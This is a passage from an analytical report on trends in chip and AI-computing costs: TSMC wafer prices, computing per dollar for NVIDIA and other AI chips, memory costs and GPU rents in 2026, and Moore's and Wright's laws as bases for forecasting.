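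TSMC's recent price increases came just as its first 5 nm equipment, installed for production in 2020, reached that age. Maruccia's *TSMC is hiking prices on its most advanced manufacturing nodes* reports an average rise of 3–4% for the most advanced nodes from January 2026, perhaps up to 10% for some, and yearly rises for 2 nm over four years. For 2027, The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027* relays a Nikkei Asia report of increases of 5–10%. Transistors on an existing node don't shrink much, so nearly all of these rises carry over to the price per transistor.

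According to the Nikkei report, TSMC wanted to offset the rising costs of materials, equipment and overseas plants. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, adds that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, had promised to avoid the abrupt price increases that memory makers imposed. A spokesperson called the pricing "strategic, not opportunistic".

Higher costs probably don't fully explain the price increases. The 2027 increases also cover 28 nm, 16 nm and 12 nm wafers, and TSMC finished writing off much of the equipment for those nodes years ago. Sims reports in *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* that TSMC may charge a further 10–15% on orders beyond customers' forecasts. Unexpected orders don't cost that much more to make, so the surcharge would mainly ration scarce capacity. TSMC's gross margin also rose from about 54% of revenue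 in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, so its revenue grew faster than its manufacturing costs.

By November 2026 the expected rises in wafer prices were larger. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that Taiwanese chip designers had received notices of increases from 10% to more than 20%, and that TSMC was asking some customers for cash on orders above a credit limit. TrendForce forecast increases of 5–20% across the industry, with the sharpest for 200 mm wafers, which come mostly from old plants. It cited rising costs and tight capacity due to demand for AI and servers.

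A new competitor's prices could show how much of TSMC's wafer price is margin. *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Rapidus plans to charge around $20,000 for a 2 nm wafer in 2027. If its process matched TSMC's in density and yield, a billion transistors would cost about $2.10, a third less than at TSMC's reported price of $30,000 per wafer. But Rapidus has no record of volume production, and its government backing could let it sell below cost.

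## Computing per dollar: the price of AI chips

AI developers care about transistors only as a means of doing calculations, so computing per dollar measures what their money buys. NVIDIA's H100 does about 10^15 operations a second (FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, so at $30,000 it offers 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Running at full speed for a year, it would do about 10^18 operations for each dollar of its price.

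### Measuring speed and price

Computing per dollar depends heavily on the length of the numbers a chip processes, which can be 64 bits, 32, 16 or fewer. Longer numbers are more precise but take more circuitry to multiply, and as a rough rule a chip works twice as fast when the length halves. The H100 therefore offers twice as much computing per dollar for programs that need only 8-bit numbers as for those that need 16-bit numbers. In its newest estimates, Epoch AI adjusts for length by multiplying operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 then scores about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations a second at either length.

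The speed on a chip's specification sheet is its peak speed, calculated as if every arithmetic unit were busy and the clock were running at its highest rate, which a chip can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot. Real programs run slower, often because data arrive from memory too slowly. Most long-run studies still use peak speed because no single benchmark covers both the chips of 2007 and those of 2025.

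Prices are harder to establish because NVIDIA usually publishes no official price for its top data-centre chips, and large buyers negotiate. Some estimates cover only the chip, while others include a share of the server, as Epoch AI has done by dividing the price of an eight-chip server by eight. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts for inflation, but many academic studies do not.

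Many users rent chips by the hour. A $30,000 chip that runs for five years costs its owner about $0.68 an hour. In mid-October 2026 the rent of an H100 was $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That is four times the owner's cost for the chip, and the difference has to pay for the server, the building, electricity, staff, idle hours and profit. Rents also rise within weeks when chips are scarce, so computing per dollar can rise for buyers and fall for renters in the same year.

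### Eighteen years of NVIDIA chips

The MIT study *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 NVIDIA data-centre chips released from 2007 to 2025. It fits an exponential curve, Y = αe^(βt), to each quantity, where t is the year. The annual growth rate is then e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2/β. For the 16-bit speed of the best chips, β is about 0.52, so speed grew by 68.7% a year and doubled every 1.3 years.

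One set of curves is fitted to all the chips and another to the best chip of each year, meaning the one with the highest average speed across 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers. The table shows growth per year, with prices not adjusted for inflation. The 37% for the best chips comes from dividing the growth factor for speed by the one for price (1.687/1.227).

| Quantity | Best chip of each year | All chips |
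|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| 32-bit speed | about 58% | 51.4% |
| Memory size | 29.8% | 23.4% |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| Price at launch | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| Power rating | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 37% | 40.8% |
| Memory size per dollar | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 5.6% | 7.8% |

At the growth rates for the best chips, speed rises about 12,000-fold over 18 years and price rises about 40-fold. Computing per dollar therefore rises about 300-fold, while memory per dollar rises less than threefold.

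Computing per dollar has improved slightly more slowly for top-end AI chips than for AI chips as a whole, because top-end prices have risen faster. Adjusted for inflation, both rates of improvement would be three to four percentage points higher.

The 68.7% rate includes a jump in the middle of the period. NVIDIA's chips had no circuits for 16-bit numbers until 2016, so the study uses their 32-bit speed for earlier years. In 2017 NVIDIA added Tensor Cores, units that only multiply small grids of numbers, the main operation in AI work. Together, the 16-bit circuits and Tensor Cores raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Without that gain, growth over the 18 years would average about 48% a year, much closer to Moore's 41%.

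The price data are weaker than the speed data. The team could not find a reliable launch price for about a third of the chips and left those out of the per-dollar calculations. Large cloud companies may also have paid well below the published price for the rest.

### Estimates from 30% to 49% a year

Other studies have found quite different rates for computing per dollar.

| Estimate | Chips | Speed measured in | Growth per year |
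|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 16-bit operations | 41% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | the same | 32-bit operations | 31% |
| Epoch AI, earlier studies | about 170 devices from many makers | 16- or 32-bit operations | 30% |
| Baily and colleagues | NVIDIA and AMD chips of all classes | 32-bit operations | 32% |
| Epoch AI, latest | 24 AI chips, weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | bit-operations | 49% |

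Martin Baily and his colleagues reported their result as a 24% yearly fall in the price of computing, which the table converts.

The first four rows show similar results for 32-bit computing per dollar, even though the studies' estimates of speed growth differ. Epoch AI's earlier work found that 32-bit speed grew 28% a year, while the MIT study found 51%. Epoch AI gave equal weight to many devices that few people use for AI, and it treated Tensor Cores as a separate trend from the chips' ordinary arithmetic units. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts growth in 16-bit speed at 36% a year and describes the gains from Tensor Cores as additional. Del Sozzo and colleagues count Tensor Cores and ordinary units together because both compete for the same space on the chip. Their approach seems better for a buyer, who chooses a whole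 chip. But the prices of the products they follow rose 15% a year, which cancels most of the extra speed.

Epoch AI's latest estimate instead measures how much computing the average dollar bought in each quarter. It divides the combined speed of all the chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in 2025 dollars. Computing per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 in late 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, or 45% a year without adjusting for inflation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

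The interval is wide because the gains came unevenly. Until mid-2024 buyers mostly bought H100s, and computing per dollar grew by 6% a year. Computing per dollar then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Three years of data include only one such switch, so the 49% rate is a weak guide to the next decade. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still showed the 49% rate in November 2026.

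Differences between chips on sale at the same time are larger than any year's progress. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 a dollar spent on Google's v6e TPU bought 5.9 times as much computing as a dollar spent on an H100, and a dollar spent on the version of Blackwell in NVIDIA's GB300 systems bought 2.3 times as much. Google's figure looks especially good because Google designs the TPU for its own use, so Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas NVIDIA's customers also pay NVIDIA's profit.

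### Huang's law

NVIDIA describes much faster progress in its chips. "Huang's law", named after Jensen Huang, has no fixed wording, but in 2024 he presented it as a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years. His comparison starts with the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion operations a second, and ends with Blackwell in 2024, at 20,000 trillion. That is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

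Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the line runs through only five chips and mixes number lengths, using 16-bit numbers for the P100 and 4-bit numbers for Blackwell. Blackwell's figure also counts a feature that skips multiplications by zero, which doubles the rated speed if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. The highest growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues find, for 16-bit numbers with zero-skipping, is 73% a year.

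Excluding the gains from shorter numbers (a factor of 4) and skipped zeros (a factor of 2) leaves an increase of about 130-fold in eight years. That is 84% a year, so the choice of format explains only part of the gap. Much of the rest comes from the starting point, because the P100 was the last flagship before Tensor Cores.

Huang's law still fairly describes what happened for some users. Many companies now run trained AI models with 4-bit numbers, and for them the factor of 4 was a real gain. The law is much worse as a forecast, because numbers cannot keep getting shorter.

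### Where the speed came from

The same two chips show how much each kind of improvement contributed, measured as shares on a logarithmic scale. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on a 610 mm² die. Blackwell has 208 billion on two dies, each assumed in the table to be 800 mm².

| Source of the gain, 2016 to 2024 | Factor | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Higher transistor density | 5.2 | 24% |
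| More silicon per package | 2.6 | 14% |
| Specialised units and other design changes | 9.7 | 33% |
| Shorter numbers (16 bits to 4) | 4 | 20% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 10% |

Density, the part of the gain most clearly due to Moore's law, accounts for only a quarter. The largest share came from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. An ordinary arithmetic unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The first Tensor Cores did 64 of each because they multiplied two four-by-four grids at once. The 9.7 in the table is the gain that the other factors don't explain, so it also includes higher clock speeds.

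The speed gains from using shorter numbers have almost run out. Going from 4 bits to 1 could at most quadruple the speed again, and a 1-bit number can take only two values. Epoch AI sees little or no room for further gains of this kind. Skipping zeros doubled the speed only once, and programs with the wrong pattern of zeros get no speedup from it.

Specialisation is harder to judge. NVIDIA can't repeat some of its gains, such as those from introducing Tensor Cores and from giving up 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need and AI developers don't, to make room for more AI units. The 64-bit speed of its best chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and is very low in the B300 of 2025. But Rubin's advertised speed on 4-bit numbers is five times Blackwell's with only 1.6 times the transistors, so designers were still finding large gains in 2026, at least in peak speed.

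Some of the latest gains apply only to 4-bit numbers. A chip normally runs twice as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, but the B300 runs 3.1 times as fast, with 14,000 trillion operations a second against 4,500 trillion. Its score in bit-operations is therefore 56% higher at 4 bits than at 8. Someone whose model needs 8-bit numbers gets much less from the B300 than its headline 4-bit figure suggests.

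Chip makers can keep increasing density and adding silicon, but both cost money because the price of a transistor has hardly fallen since 2020. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue at the same rates, because many of the gains came from short-term measures such as using numbers with fewer bits and putting several dies in one package.

### Memory costs more than the processor

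The dies that do the calculating account for a small part of the cost of making an AI chip. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the cost of each component in the AI chips that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon design, and multiplied these costs by the number of chips produced. It based the estimates on company accounts, suppliers' filings and analysts' reports. The ranges show how far each share could move if all the cost estimates were off in the least favourable direction.

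| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 | Range for late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 52% | 63% | 54–73% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% | 9–22% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% | 9–19% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | 7–12% |

Spending on these components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Even at the extremes of the estimated ranges, memory costs more than all the other components combined. Epoch AI's estimates cover only the chip and its package, not servers, networking, cooling or buildings.

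Components made up roughly a quarter of what buyers paid for AI chips in 2025, and the logic dies alone 3% or 4%. These shares are based on Epoch AI's sales figures, which add up to about $196 billion. They are rough because the sales figures include some Chinese chips that the component estimates leave out. Even if TSMC halved its wafer prices and chip designers passed on the full saving, AI chips would become only about 2% cheaper. Most of the price is the designer's profit and other costs, and NVIDIA can charge it because demand exceeds supply.

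Higher density can still raise computing per dollar by making each chip faster. Suppose a new process put twice as many transistors on a die at the same cost per transistor. Peak speed would double, and so would the cost of the logic, but the total component cost would rise by only 13%.

Whether users get that speed depends on memory. The P100 could do 26 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, and the H100 can do about 295. A program that uses each number once, for one multiplication and one addition, does one operation per byte, so it would run an H100 at less than 1% of its peak speed. Programmers avoid this by reusing data while it is on the chip, such as by answering many users' questions in one batch. Where they can't, speed rises only as fast as memory bandwidth. Bandwidth per dollar grew by 5.6% a year for the best chips, and at that rate it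 takes nearly 13 years to double, compared with a little over two years for peak speed per dollar.

### Rents and memory prices in 2026

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the largest in his 25 years in the industry, according to Epoch AI. The same companies supply memory for phones, cars and ordinary servers, so the shortage raised prices there too.

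Makers and buyers of high-bandwidth memory set prices in private contracts, but cloud companies publish what they charge for ordinary server memory. Nebius, which rents out computing, raised that price by 41% on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. If the price of high-bandwidth memory rose by the same percentage, an AI chip's components would cost about 26% more. The chip itself would cost about 7% more if the designer passed on only the extra cost. That would offset only a few months of normal progress in computing per dollar.

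Rents rose far more. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a late-October analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, based on figures from Ornn Data. Since January, rents had risen 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200, a Blackwell chip, and 35% for the H100. A dollar therefore bought 62% less H200 time, 55% less B200 time and 26% less H100 time. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and might be expected to stress strong demand, but the rent figures come from a separate firm.

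Rents did not rise steadily. At one point in the first quarter, rents for the H100 and B200 were about 23% below their January level, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). They began to recover in the spring, so a trend measured in March would have shown computing getting cheaper for renters.

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. It costs more to rent, so it provides fewer peak FLOP/s per dollar, and its rent rose more than four times as fast as the H100's in 2026. Renters were apparently paying for memory, which peak FLOP/s doesn't measure.

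Nebius's price list allows a comparison of different chips at a single seller. The last two columns give how many 16-bit operations a dollar buys at peak speed, in units of 10^17.

| Chip | Hourly rent before October | Hourly rent from 1 October | Operations per dollar before | Operations per dollar after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
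| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 10.3 | 8.5 |

The B200 gives more computing per dollar than the B300 on 16-bit numbers, but on 4-bit numbers the B300 gives almost 40% more. A customer who moved from the H100 to the B200 on the day prices rose got only about 3% more computing per dollar than before, because the price increase canceled most of the newer chip's advantage.

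Computing per dollar fell for renters in 2026 on nearly any measure, but the level of rents is much less certain. In mid-October the median advertised rent of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, according to EconoTimes, 29% more than the $2.74 that customers in the transaction index paid. Nebius was asking $4.50.

There is less evidence for buyers, because Epoch AI's sales series stops at the end of 2025. Higher rents make a chip more valuable to own, so NVIDIA can raise prices and companies that bought early benefit. Under the usual accounting, a chip loses a sixth of its original value each year for six years. Andreessen Horowitz found rents between 9% and 143% above what that schedule implies.

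### A ceiling for computing per dollar

Long-range forecasts need some assumption about where the gains end. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lets users set a ceiling on computing per dollar. The model starts from the H100, at about 10^18 operations a year per dollar. If the ceiling were 100,000 times higher, computing per dollar would take about 37 years to reach it at a constant growth rate of 37% a year, the MIT study's rate for the best chips (ln(100,000)/ln(1.37) ≈ 36.6).

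GATE doesn't assume constant growth, however. In the model, the growth rate shrinks as hardware approaches the ceiling:

growth rate = unconstrained rate × (log of ceiling − log of current level) / (log of ceiling − log of starting level)

When computing per dollar is halfway to its ceiling on a logarithmic scale, it grows half as fast as it would without a ceiling. In the full model, the unconstrained rate also depends on research spending, but holding that rate at 37% a year isolates the effect of the ceiling.

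| Years from the start | Gain with constant growth | Gain with growth slowing towards the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23-fold | 16-fold |
| 20 | 540-fold | 130-fold |
| 37 | about 100,000-fold | about 1,500-fold |

Over ten years, the ceiling makes a modest difference to the forecast, about as much as lowering the growth rate from 37% to 32%. After 37 years, the forecasts with and without the ceiling differ by a factor of about 70.

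Electricity would probably become the tighter limit long before then. At 100,000 times the H100's computing per dollar, hardware as fast as an H100 would cost 30 cents. Running it for five years would still take about $15 of electricity, even at the estimated limit of energy efficiency for conventional chips, about 207 times the H100's. The combined cost of hardware and electricity could fall by a factor of roughly 2,000 rather than 100,000.

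## Why the trends lasted and how far a straight line can be trusted

Anyone who forecasts that computing per dollar will keep growing by 37% a year is extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The past data lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart.
2. Whatever kept them on that line will persist.
3. No physical or financial limit will bind within the forecast period.

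A chart can show that a trend held in the past, but not that it will continue. The clock speeds of Intel's processors also followed a fairly straight line through the 1990s, then fell below it within a few years because voltages had stopped falling. A forecaster therefore needs to know why a trend lasted, as well as how long.

### How straight the line was

Moore's 1975 chart has a few points from the early 1960s, a cluster from the early 1970s and nothing between 1965 and 1968. Moore later explained that he left out the products of those years because none came close to the most complex chip that manufacturers could have made. This suited his purpose of showing what manufacturing allowed. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart in the journal *Science* as a record of circuit complexity in general, and readers saw nearly twenty years of unbroken growth.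 The line would have sagged in the middle if it had included the chips of 1965 to 1968.

People also kept changing what Moore's law measured, even after Moore had switched from the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest to the largest number per chip. By the early 1980s many applied the law to the density of memory chips, and later to the transistor counts or speed of processors. Each change had a reason, but someone who picks the measure after seeing the data can usually find one that has doubled about every two years.

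In Moore's defence, he announced the slower rate in 1975, before there was data to confirm it. He also had inside knowledge that few forecasters have. The last point on his 1965 chart was a chip that Fairchild had not yet released, and he reckoned he knew about new products a year or two before most people.

### A target that companies planned around

A new generation of chips needs materials, machines and design software from many companies, and each must invest years before it can sell anything. A machine that prints finer lines is useless until another company sells a light-sensitive coating that can hold them. Moore's law gave these companies a common timetable. In 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, turned it into a published roadmap, which became international in 1999. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003)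 describes the law as "an act of will" that engineers sustain because the economic reward is so large.

Companies that strayed from the timetable lost ground to competitors. In the late 1970s most American firms tried to use next-generation techniques in their 64-kilobit memory chips and ran into delays. Japanese firms upgraded their 16-kilobit designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. The cost of making a memory chip fell quickly as a firm produced more of them, so latecomers had to match low prices while their own costs were still high. By 1983 Japanese firms held three quarters of the world market for this kind of memory.

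A roadmap can help fulfil its own forecasts by coordinating suppliers, but it doesn't make customers want bigger chips. The 1994 roadmap forecast 70 nm features and 64-gigabit memory chips for 2010. By then manufacturers had gone well below 70 nm, but the largest memory chips in volume production held about 4 gigabits, a sixteenth of the forecast. An article in Semiconductor Digest had noted in 2003 that no mass market existed for a 4-gigabit chip.

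The conditions that made the target work have also changed. The industry published the last edition of its international roadmap in 2016. TSMC still announces new processes years ahead, and its suppliers plan around them, but with so few competitors left at the leading edge, it faces much less danger from a rival getting there first.

### More research for each doubling

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research the trend required. They divided the main chip companies' total research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers to get a rough number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, while transistor density kept growing by about 35% a year, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

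An 18-fold rise in the number of researchers over 43 years is about 7% a year, or a doubling every ten years. If the chip industry still had to add researchers at that rate, and skilled wages rose by 3.5% a year, its research budget would have to grow by about 11% a year. Chip sales grew by 6% a year from 1995 to 2025. Research spending can outgrow sales for a while by taking a larger share of revenue, but not indefinitely.

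The 18-fold figure probably overstates the problem, because companies also spend research money on designing chips and on features unrelated to density. It also depends on treating every 35% rise as the same achievement, although a 35% rise now adds millions of times as many transistors to a chip as it did in 1971. But forecasters extend the percentage growth rate, so they need to know what it takes to sustain that rate. The steady growth so far came from a steep rise in research effort, and it will continue only if that rise continues.

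Some of the savings that paid for this effort have run out. According to Semiconductor Digest, yields of 20–40% were common for leading products in the 1970s, and by the 1990s chipmakers expected 80–90%. Raising the yield from 30% to 85% cuts the cost of a working chip by 65%, but raising it from 85% to 100% would cut that cost by only 15%.

Faster machines and larger wafers also helped. In 1980, a lithography machine cost $500,000 and could process 40 four-inch wafers an hour. In 2003, one cost about $10 million and could process 90 wafers of 300 mm an hour. The price of a machine rose 20-fold, but the cost per square centimetre of silicon processed per hour stayed at about $155. An EUV scanner that costs $200 million and processes about 200 wafers an hour works out at about $1,400 on the same measure. That is nine times the 2003 figure, or about five times after inflation.

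### Costs that fall with production

Time may be the wrong thing to put on the horizontal axis. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, found that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. This relationship is the experience curve, or Wright's law:

unit cost = a × Q^(−w)

Here Q is total production so far, a is a constant, and w sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated w at 0.85 for transistors in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), so each doubling cut the cost by 44%. The cut was 23% for solar panels and only 5% for wind turbines.

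According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only improvements in how a fixed design is manufactured. That fits a single process node well, since engineers find and remove causes of defects as the fab processes more wafers. A new node requires new transistors and often new machines, and Wright's aeroplane data provide no evidence about changes of that kind. Later researchers extended Wright's law to whole technologies because the data seemed to fit.

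Semiconductor Digest proposed redrawing Moore's law as an experience curve, plotting the smallest feature size against the total area of silicon that the industry had ever produced. Progress was steady in the early 1990s and sped up later in the decade when charted against time, but it slowed between 1990 and 1995 and then caught up when charted against silicon area. A forecaster in 1998 would therefore have seen an acceleration on the first chart and a return to normal on the second.

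### Six rules and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested which rule forecasts costs best. They collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies and computer hardware, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted a rule to the data up to some past year and used it to forecast later costs, then repeated this for every possible starting year. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs.

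In their comparison, "Moore's law" means that the cost of any product falls by a constant percentage each year.

| Rule | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | About as good |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, worse over long periods |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worst over short periods |
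| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and current production | Worst over long periods |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted the past well, forecast badly |

Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a technology is than from choosing the best rule. The combined rule's failure reflects the difficulty of separating the effects of time and cumulative production. The two usually rise together, so a rule with a separate term for each can fit the past with almost any weighting of the two.

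Many of these products, such as beer and industrial chemicals, had no famous target, yet their costs also fell roughly exponentially. Exponential progress therefore doesn't require a self-fulfilling target, although having one may help explain why chips improved so fast.

Nagy and colleagues used every suitable series they could find, but people tend to publish cost curves for products that succeeded, so the sample probably favors those products. It also included few cases in which yearly production fell, and more of them would have tested Goddard's rule better.

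### Why time and production give the same line

If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, so that Q = Q₀e^(gt), Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart against time. Moore's law with a rate of wg therefore gives the same forecast, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979.

Transistors fit the identity well. Lafond and colleagues estimated g at 0.582 a year, or 79% growth. Multiplying by w = 0.849 gives a logarithmic cost decline of 0.494 a year, close to the measured 0.498. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, but we can't tell from the data whether the passage of time or the growth in production was responsible.

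Separating the two requires cumulative production to grow unevenly, which it rarely does because each year's output is small compared with everything made before. For magnesium, the standard deviation of yearly growth, in logarithmic terms, was 0.63 for annual output and 0.21 for cumulative output.

Lafond and colleagues compared forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law for 51 products. The Wright's law forecasts were only slightly better, even though they had the large advantage of using actual future production figures. A real forecaster would also have to predict production, and errors in that prediction could easily cancel the gain.

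### If AI demand speeds up production

The two laws predict different costs during a boom in demand. Nagy and colleagues make this point about solar panels, but it applies equally to chips. Suppose AI doubles the growth rate of transistor production from g to 2g. Costs would keep falling at the old rate if they depend on time, but would fall faster if they depend on cumulative production. They would not immediately fall twice as fast, because cumulative production includes all the transistors made before the boom. After t years of the boom, cumulative production has grown by a factor of (1 + e^(2gt))/2.

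The table applies this with w = 0.849, first to the historical growth rate of transistor output and then to a slower one. The growth rates double in logarithmic terms.

| Output growth before and during the boom | Length of boom | Fall in cost under Moore's law | Fall in cost under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% a year, then 220% | 5 years | 12-fold | 78-fold |
| 20% a year, then 44% | 5 years | 2.2-fold | 3.0-fold |
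| 20% a year, then 44% | 10 years | 4.7-fold | 13-fold |

At the slower growth rates, the two laws differ by only about a third after five years, which is less than the uncertainty in the price of a 2 nm wafer. Even with a large AI boom, settling the question would therefore take most of a decade.

The result also depends on what counts as production. If processes below 10 nm make up 5% of output, more than their share of capacity in 2019, and AI raises their growth from 20% to 40% a year, total output grows only about one percentage point faster. The AI boom would therefore barely affect costs under Semiconductor Digest's version of the law, which counts all silicon, but would affect them a great deal under a version that counts only wafers from the newest processes.

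A deeper difficulty is that falling costs may cause production to grow, as well as the reverse. Suppose the price of transistors falls for reasons unrelated to production, and buyers respond to each 1% price cut by buying 1.18% more. Production then grows 1.18 times as fast as the price falls, and a fitted experience curve gives w = 1/1.18, or about 0.85. This matches the value for transistors, even though no learning is involved. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave it aside. If buyers' response explains most of the curve, government subsidies for chip production would increase output but hardly make chips cheaper.

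A boom in demand can raise prices in the short run, as it did for AI chip rentals and wafers in 2026. This doesn't refute Wright's law, which describes production costs, but buyers may wait years before any savings from larger output reach them.

### Predictions that the trend would end

A physical or financial limit could end the trend whatever its cause, and engineers have often believed that one was about to. In the late 1970s many expected photolithography, the printing of patterns with light, to stop being useful by the mid-1980s. Some companies spent heavily on replacements, but chipmakers still print with light. Moore said he had "learned not to predict an insurmountable roadblock". When he said in 1995 that he did not see how conventional optics could go beyond 180 nm, he admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level". Intel had been making processors with features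 smaller than a micron (1,000 nm) since the early 1990s, and manufacturers had passed 180 nm by 2001.

The forecasters mistook the limits of a method for the limits of physics. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the economics of reading DNA, describes a long exponential trend as a series of S-curves laid end to end. Each method improves slowly at first, then fast, then hardly at all as it nears its limit, and the overall line stays straight only if a new method takes over in time. According to Semiconductor Digest, this happens when the cost of improving the old method rises so steeply near its limit that a new method, too expensive at first, becomes the cheaper choice.

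People who correctly predicted that the trend would continue were often wrong about how. The same 2003 article listed light with a wavelength of 157 nm among the likely next steps for lithography and also mentioned immersion, or printing through a layer of liquid. The industry dropped the 157 nm light, kept its existing 193 nm light, and put water between the lens and the wafer, which shortens the wavelength there to about 134 nm.

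The record should not reassure forecasters too much. Failed predictions that the trends would end are much better remembered than failed predictions that they would continue, such as Intel's forecast of a 10 GHz processor. Several of the supposed limits eventually took effect. Dies have reached the largest area that a lithography machine can expose, and the price of a transistor has hardly fallen since 2020. Moore's worry that costs would outrun revenue has also proved partly right, though much more slowly than he expected.

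A quantity that doubles every T years reaches a limit after T × log₂(limit ÷ current level) years. If the estimate of the limit is wrong by a factor of two, the date shifts by only one doubling time. It is harder to tell whether the limit is set by physics or only by the current method, since a new method can get past the second kind and extend the trend by decades.

### How forecast errors grow

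Even with no limit in sight, a forecast gets worse the further ahead it looks. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much worse. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y in year t = y in year t−1 + μ + noise

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the noise is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. In a random walk each shock is permanent. If a shortage makes chips 20% more expensive than the trend this year, the best forecast is that they will stay 20% above the old trend. Someone who fits a straight line through all the data instead expects costs to return to that line.

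To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add τ times the average of the past m yearly changes. The expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The term τ²/m comes from not knowing the true drift, μ. Estimating μ by averaging m noisy changes leaves an error with variance K²/m, and forecasting τ years ahead multiplies that error by τ. The two terms are equal when the forecast period is as long as the history. In 1965 Moore had six years of growth and looked ten years ahead, so by this formula nearly two thirds of his squared error should have come from uncertainty about the drift.

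Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, with 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each made from only five yearly changes. The errors grew with time as the formula implied, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The explanation they adopted was that shocks partly carry over from one year to the next, and they represented this with a parameter θ, which they set at 0.63 to match the errors. The expected squared error then becomes

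K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]

This roughly doubles the squared error over long periods. Beyond about 11 years the forecasts were also slightly too optimistic on average, though there was little data that far out. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that had not improved significantly, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. Their error ranges therefore describe technologies that kept improving, and are a weaker guide to the chance that one stops.

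### A forecast for transistor prices

Farmer and Lafond's data include 38 years of transistor costs, ending in the mid-2000s, so m = 37. The costs have a drift of −0.50 a year and noise of 0.24. The table shows what these values imply for a forecast made at the end of the series. The last two columns give one standard deviation as a factor to multiply or divide by.

| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in cost | Error if shocks are independent | Error if shocks carry over |
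|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 12-fold | 1.8 | 2.1 |
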